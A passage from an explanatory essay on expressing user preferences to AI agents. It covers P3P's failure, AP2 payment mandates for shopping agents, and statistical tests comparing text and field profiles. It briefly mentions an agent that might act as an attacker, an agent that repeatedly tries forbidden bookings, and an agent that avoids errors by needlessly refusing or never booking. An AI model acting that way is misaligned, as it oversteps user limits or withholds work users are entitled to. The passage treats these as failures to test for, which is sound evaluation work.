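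This difficulty may not be why so few people used APPEL. Most users would never have had to write a rule, because browsers could offer ready-made choices from trusted organisations, as W3C's *User Privacy Preferences* explains. Browsers didn't have to support APPEL, according to the US Department of Commerce's *APPEL (A P3P Preference Exchange Language)*. The most widely used version of P3P, in Microsoft's Internet Explorer 6, only automated decisions about blocking third-party cookies.

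P3P also failed to spread. Lorrie Cranor, who led its working group, writes in Communications of the ACM that websites had no incentive to adopt it and nobody enforced it. Out-Law News (2009) reports that W3C's lawyer blamed the browser makers and that work on P3P stopped in 2007. In IAPP's *Experts say P3P lacks transparency* (2010), Jules Polonetsky of the Future of Privacy Forum says that only the part about cookies caught on, so websites noticed P3P when their cookies stopped working, and their technicians changed the code until the cookies got through.

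As a result, many of the codes were wrong, or at least unreliable. *Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010) examined the short codes that summarise a site's cookie policy and found errors on 11,176 of 33,139 sites, about a third, according to IGERT's *Errors in privacy policies*. Even a perfect statement of Jack's preferences would have been little use if the sites' descriptions were false. A "decent employer" field in Ana's profile would have the same problem if the train operators filled in the data themselves.

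### Payment mandates for shopping agents

Payments give both sides a stronger reason to get the codes right. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is an open standard for purchases by AI agents. It uses mandates, which are digitally signed permissions to buy something.

An early version of the AP2 mandate was a small hybrid profile. In one example, a text field contains "I'd like some cool red shoes in my size", and coded fields require that the shoes be refundable and set when the permission expires. The fields for particular merchants and products are empty, so the agent has to decide what counts as cool after the user has signed.

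In the current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a user who won't be present for the purchase instead signs an "open" mandate listing constraints, and the agent later completes it for a specific basket. The constraints the specification defines are all coded, and cover merchants, acceptable items, the amount, a total budget, dates, means of payment and how often the agent may buy. Ordinary code has to check them, because the designers assume the agent itself might be an attacker.

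In this design, the user still starts with text, but the text is only a request. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The agent must repeat back what it thinks it should buy, and the user must approve it on a screen that no language model controls. "Close to the main stage" could then become a list of acceptable tickets. The agent still has to interpret the phrase, but it does so before the user signs. However, a fixed list can't include a good seat that goes on sale the next day.

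AP2 also handles unknown codes more safely than Jack's third rule did. If the merchant's software doesn't recognise a constraint, it must treat the constraint as failed and can send the purchase back for the user to approve. Developers can add new kinds of constraint, but each needs a procedure for checking it, and nobody has one for "treats its cleaners decently". Ana's agent could instead turn that requirement into a list of operators she approves of, but would have to review the list when the operators' behaviour changed.

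Coded limits can still be wrong. The documentation defines the maximum amount in cents, and one of its examples uses 20000 for $200. But the example directly below the definition has a maximum of 100.50. A developer who copied that format and entered Ana's 150 as 150.00 would set a limit of 1.50. If the approval screen showed the coded limit in words, Ana could catch the error before signing.

### Comparing text and fields on the same choices

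Suppose Ana's agent predicts 40 held-out choices, once from her text and once from her fields. Text gets 30 right and fields get 28. The totals hide the fact that these are the same 40 trips:

| | Fields right | Fields wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Text right | 23 | 7 |
| Text wrong | 5 | 5 |

The 28 trips on which both were right or both were wrong can't show which format is better. On the other 12, text won 7 and fields won 5. If the formats were equally good, each of those 12 would be like a coin toss, so the probability of a split at least this uneven is

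*p* = 2 × (792 + 495 + 220 + 66 + 12 + 1) / 4,096 = 0.77

The numbers in brackets are how many ways 12 tosses can give 7, 8, 9, 10, 11 or 12 heads. The factor of 2 accounts for equally uneven splits in favour of fields, and 4,096 is the number of possible sequences. This calculation is the exact version of McNemar's test. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about three times in four, so Ana has no reason yet to prefer either format.

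Both formats may still be good enough to use. If Ana repeats 34 of her 40 choices when asked again, text reaches 88% of that benchmark (30/34) and fields reach 82% (28/34).

With 12 disagreements, the split would have to be at least 10 to 2, a difference of 20 percentage points, for *p* to fall below 0.05. Even if text were 20 points better, 12 disagreements would split that unevenly only about two-thirds of the time.

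A difference of five points takes far more data. If the formats disagree on 30% of choices and the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of choices needed is about

(1.96√0.30 + 0.84√(0.30 − 0.05²))² / 0.05² ≈ 940

At 40 bookings a year, Ana would need more than 23 years to make enough choices for the test. A company could instead pool 40 choices from each of 24 users, but it would probably need more users because one person's choices tend to be similar. Averaging across users could also hide that text suits some of them and fields suit others.

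Ana can learn more from looking at each of the 12 disagreements than from the score. If price decided all five trips that only the fields got right, her text needs a specific price. She needs to add a condition to her form for trips with her son if those were the seven that only the text got right. An agent that always picked the better of the two predictions would get 35 trips right, the most that choosing between them could achieve. Once she has used these trips to improve her profile, they are no longer held out, so she needs new ones to test the hybrid.

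### Counting harm separately

Two agents can each get 30 of 40 choices right, yet one can make much more serious mistakes than the other. One might choose the 10:15 when Ana would have taken the 11:15, while the other might make her miss three dinners with her father. A tester should therefore count broken hard constraints separately, so that good guesses elsewhere don't make up for them.

Held-out choices are a poor way to find such failures, because few of them could break a constraint. If only six of the 40 trips could have clashed with dinner and the agent got all six right, its true failure rate on such trips could still be as high as 39% (1 − 0.05^(1/6), at 95% confidence). With no failures in 60 invented trips, the upper bound would be about 5%, as long as those trips resembled the real ones. Testing them would take almost none of Ana's time, because a program can check without asking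 her whether she would reach her father's house by 18:00.

If the booking tool enforces the constraint, the tester should also count the bookings the tool rejects. An agent that tries to book a late train every Friday hasn't understood the constraint, and it could do damage where no tool checks its work. The tester should count needless refusals and questions too, because an agent could avoid breaking any constraint by never booking anything.

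The last test is to reword the text and see whether the bookings change. "I'd rather take the train, but not when my son is with me" could become "Trains are my first choice, except when I'm travelling with my son". Ana should confirm that each new version means the same, since changing "people" to "staff", for example, would remove an ambiguity. The tester should first run the original text twice, because a model can produce different bookings from the same text. If two runs of the original differ on 2 of 40 trips and the reworded version differs on 9, the rewording probably caused most of the changes. The tester can then reword one sentence at a time to find which one caused them, and Ana can add an example to that sentence or turn it into a field.
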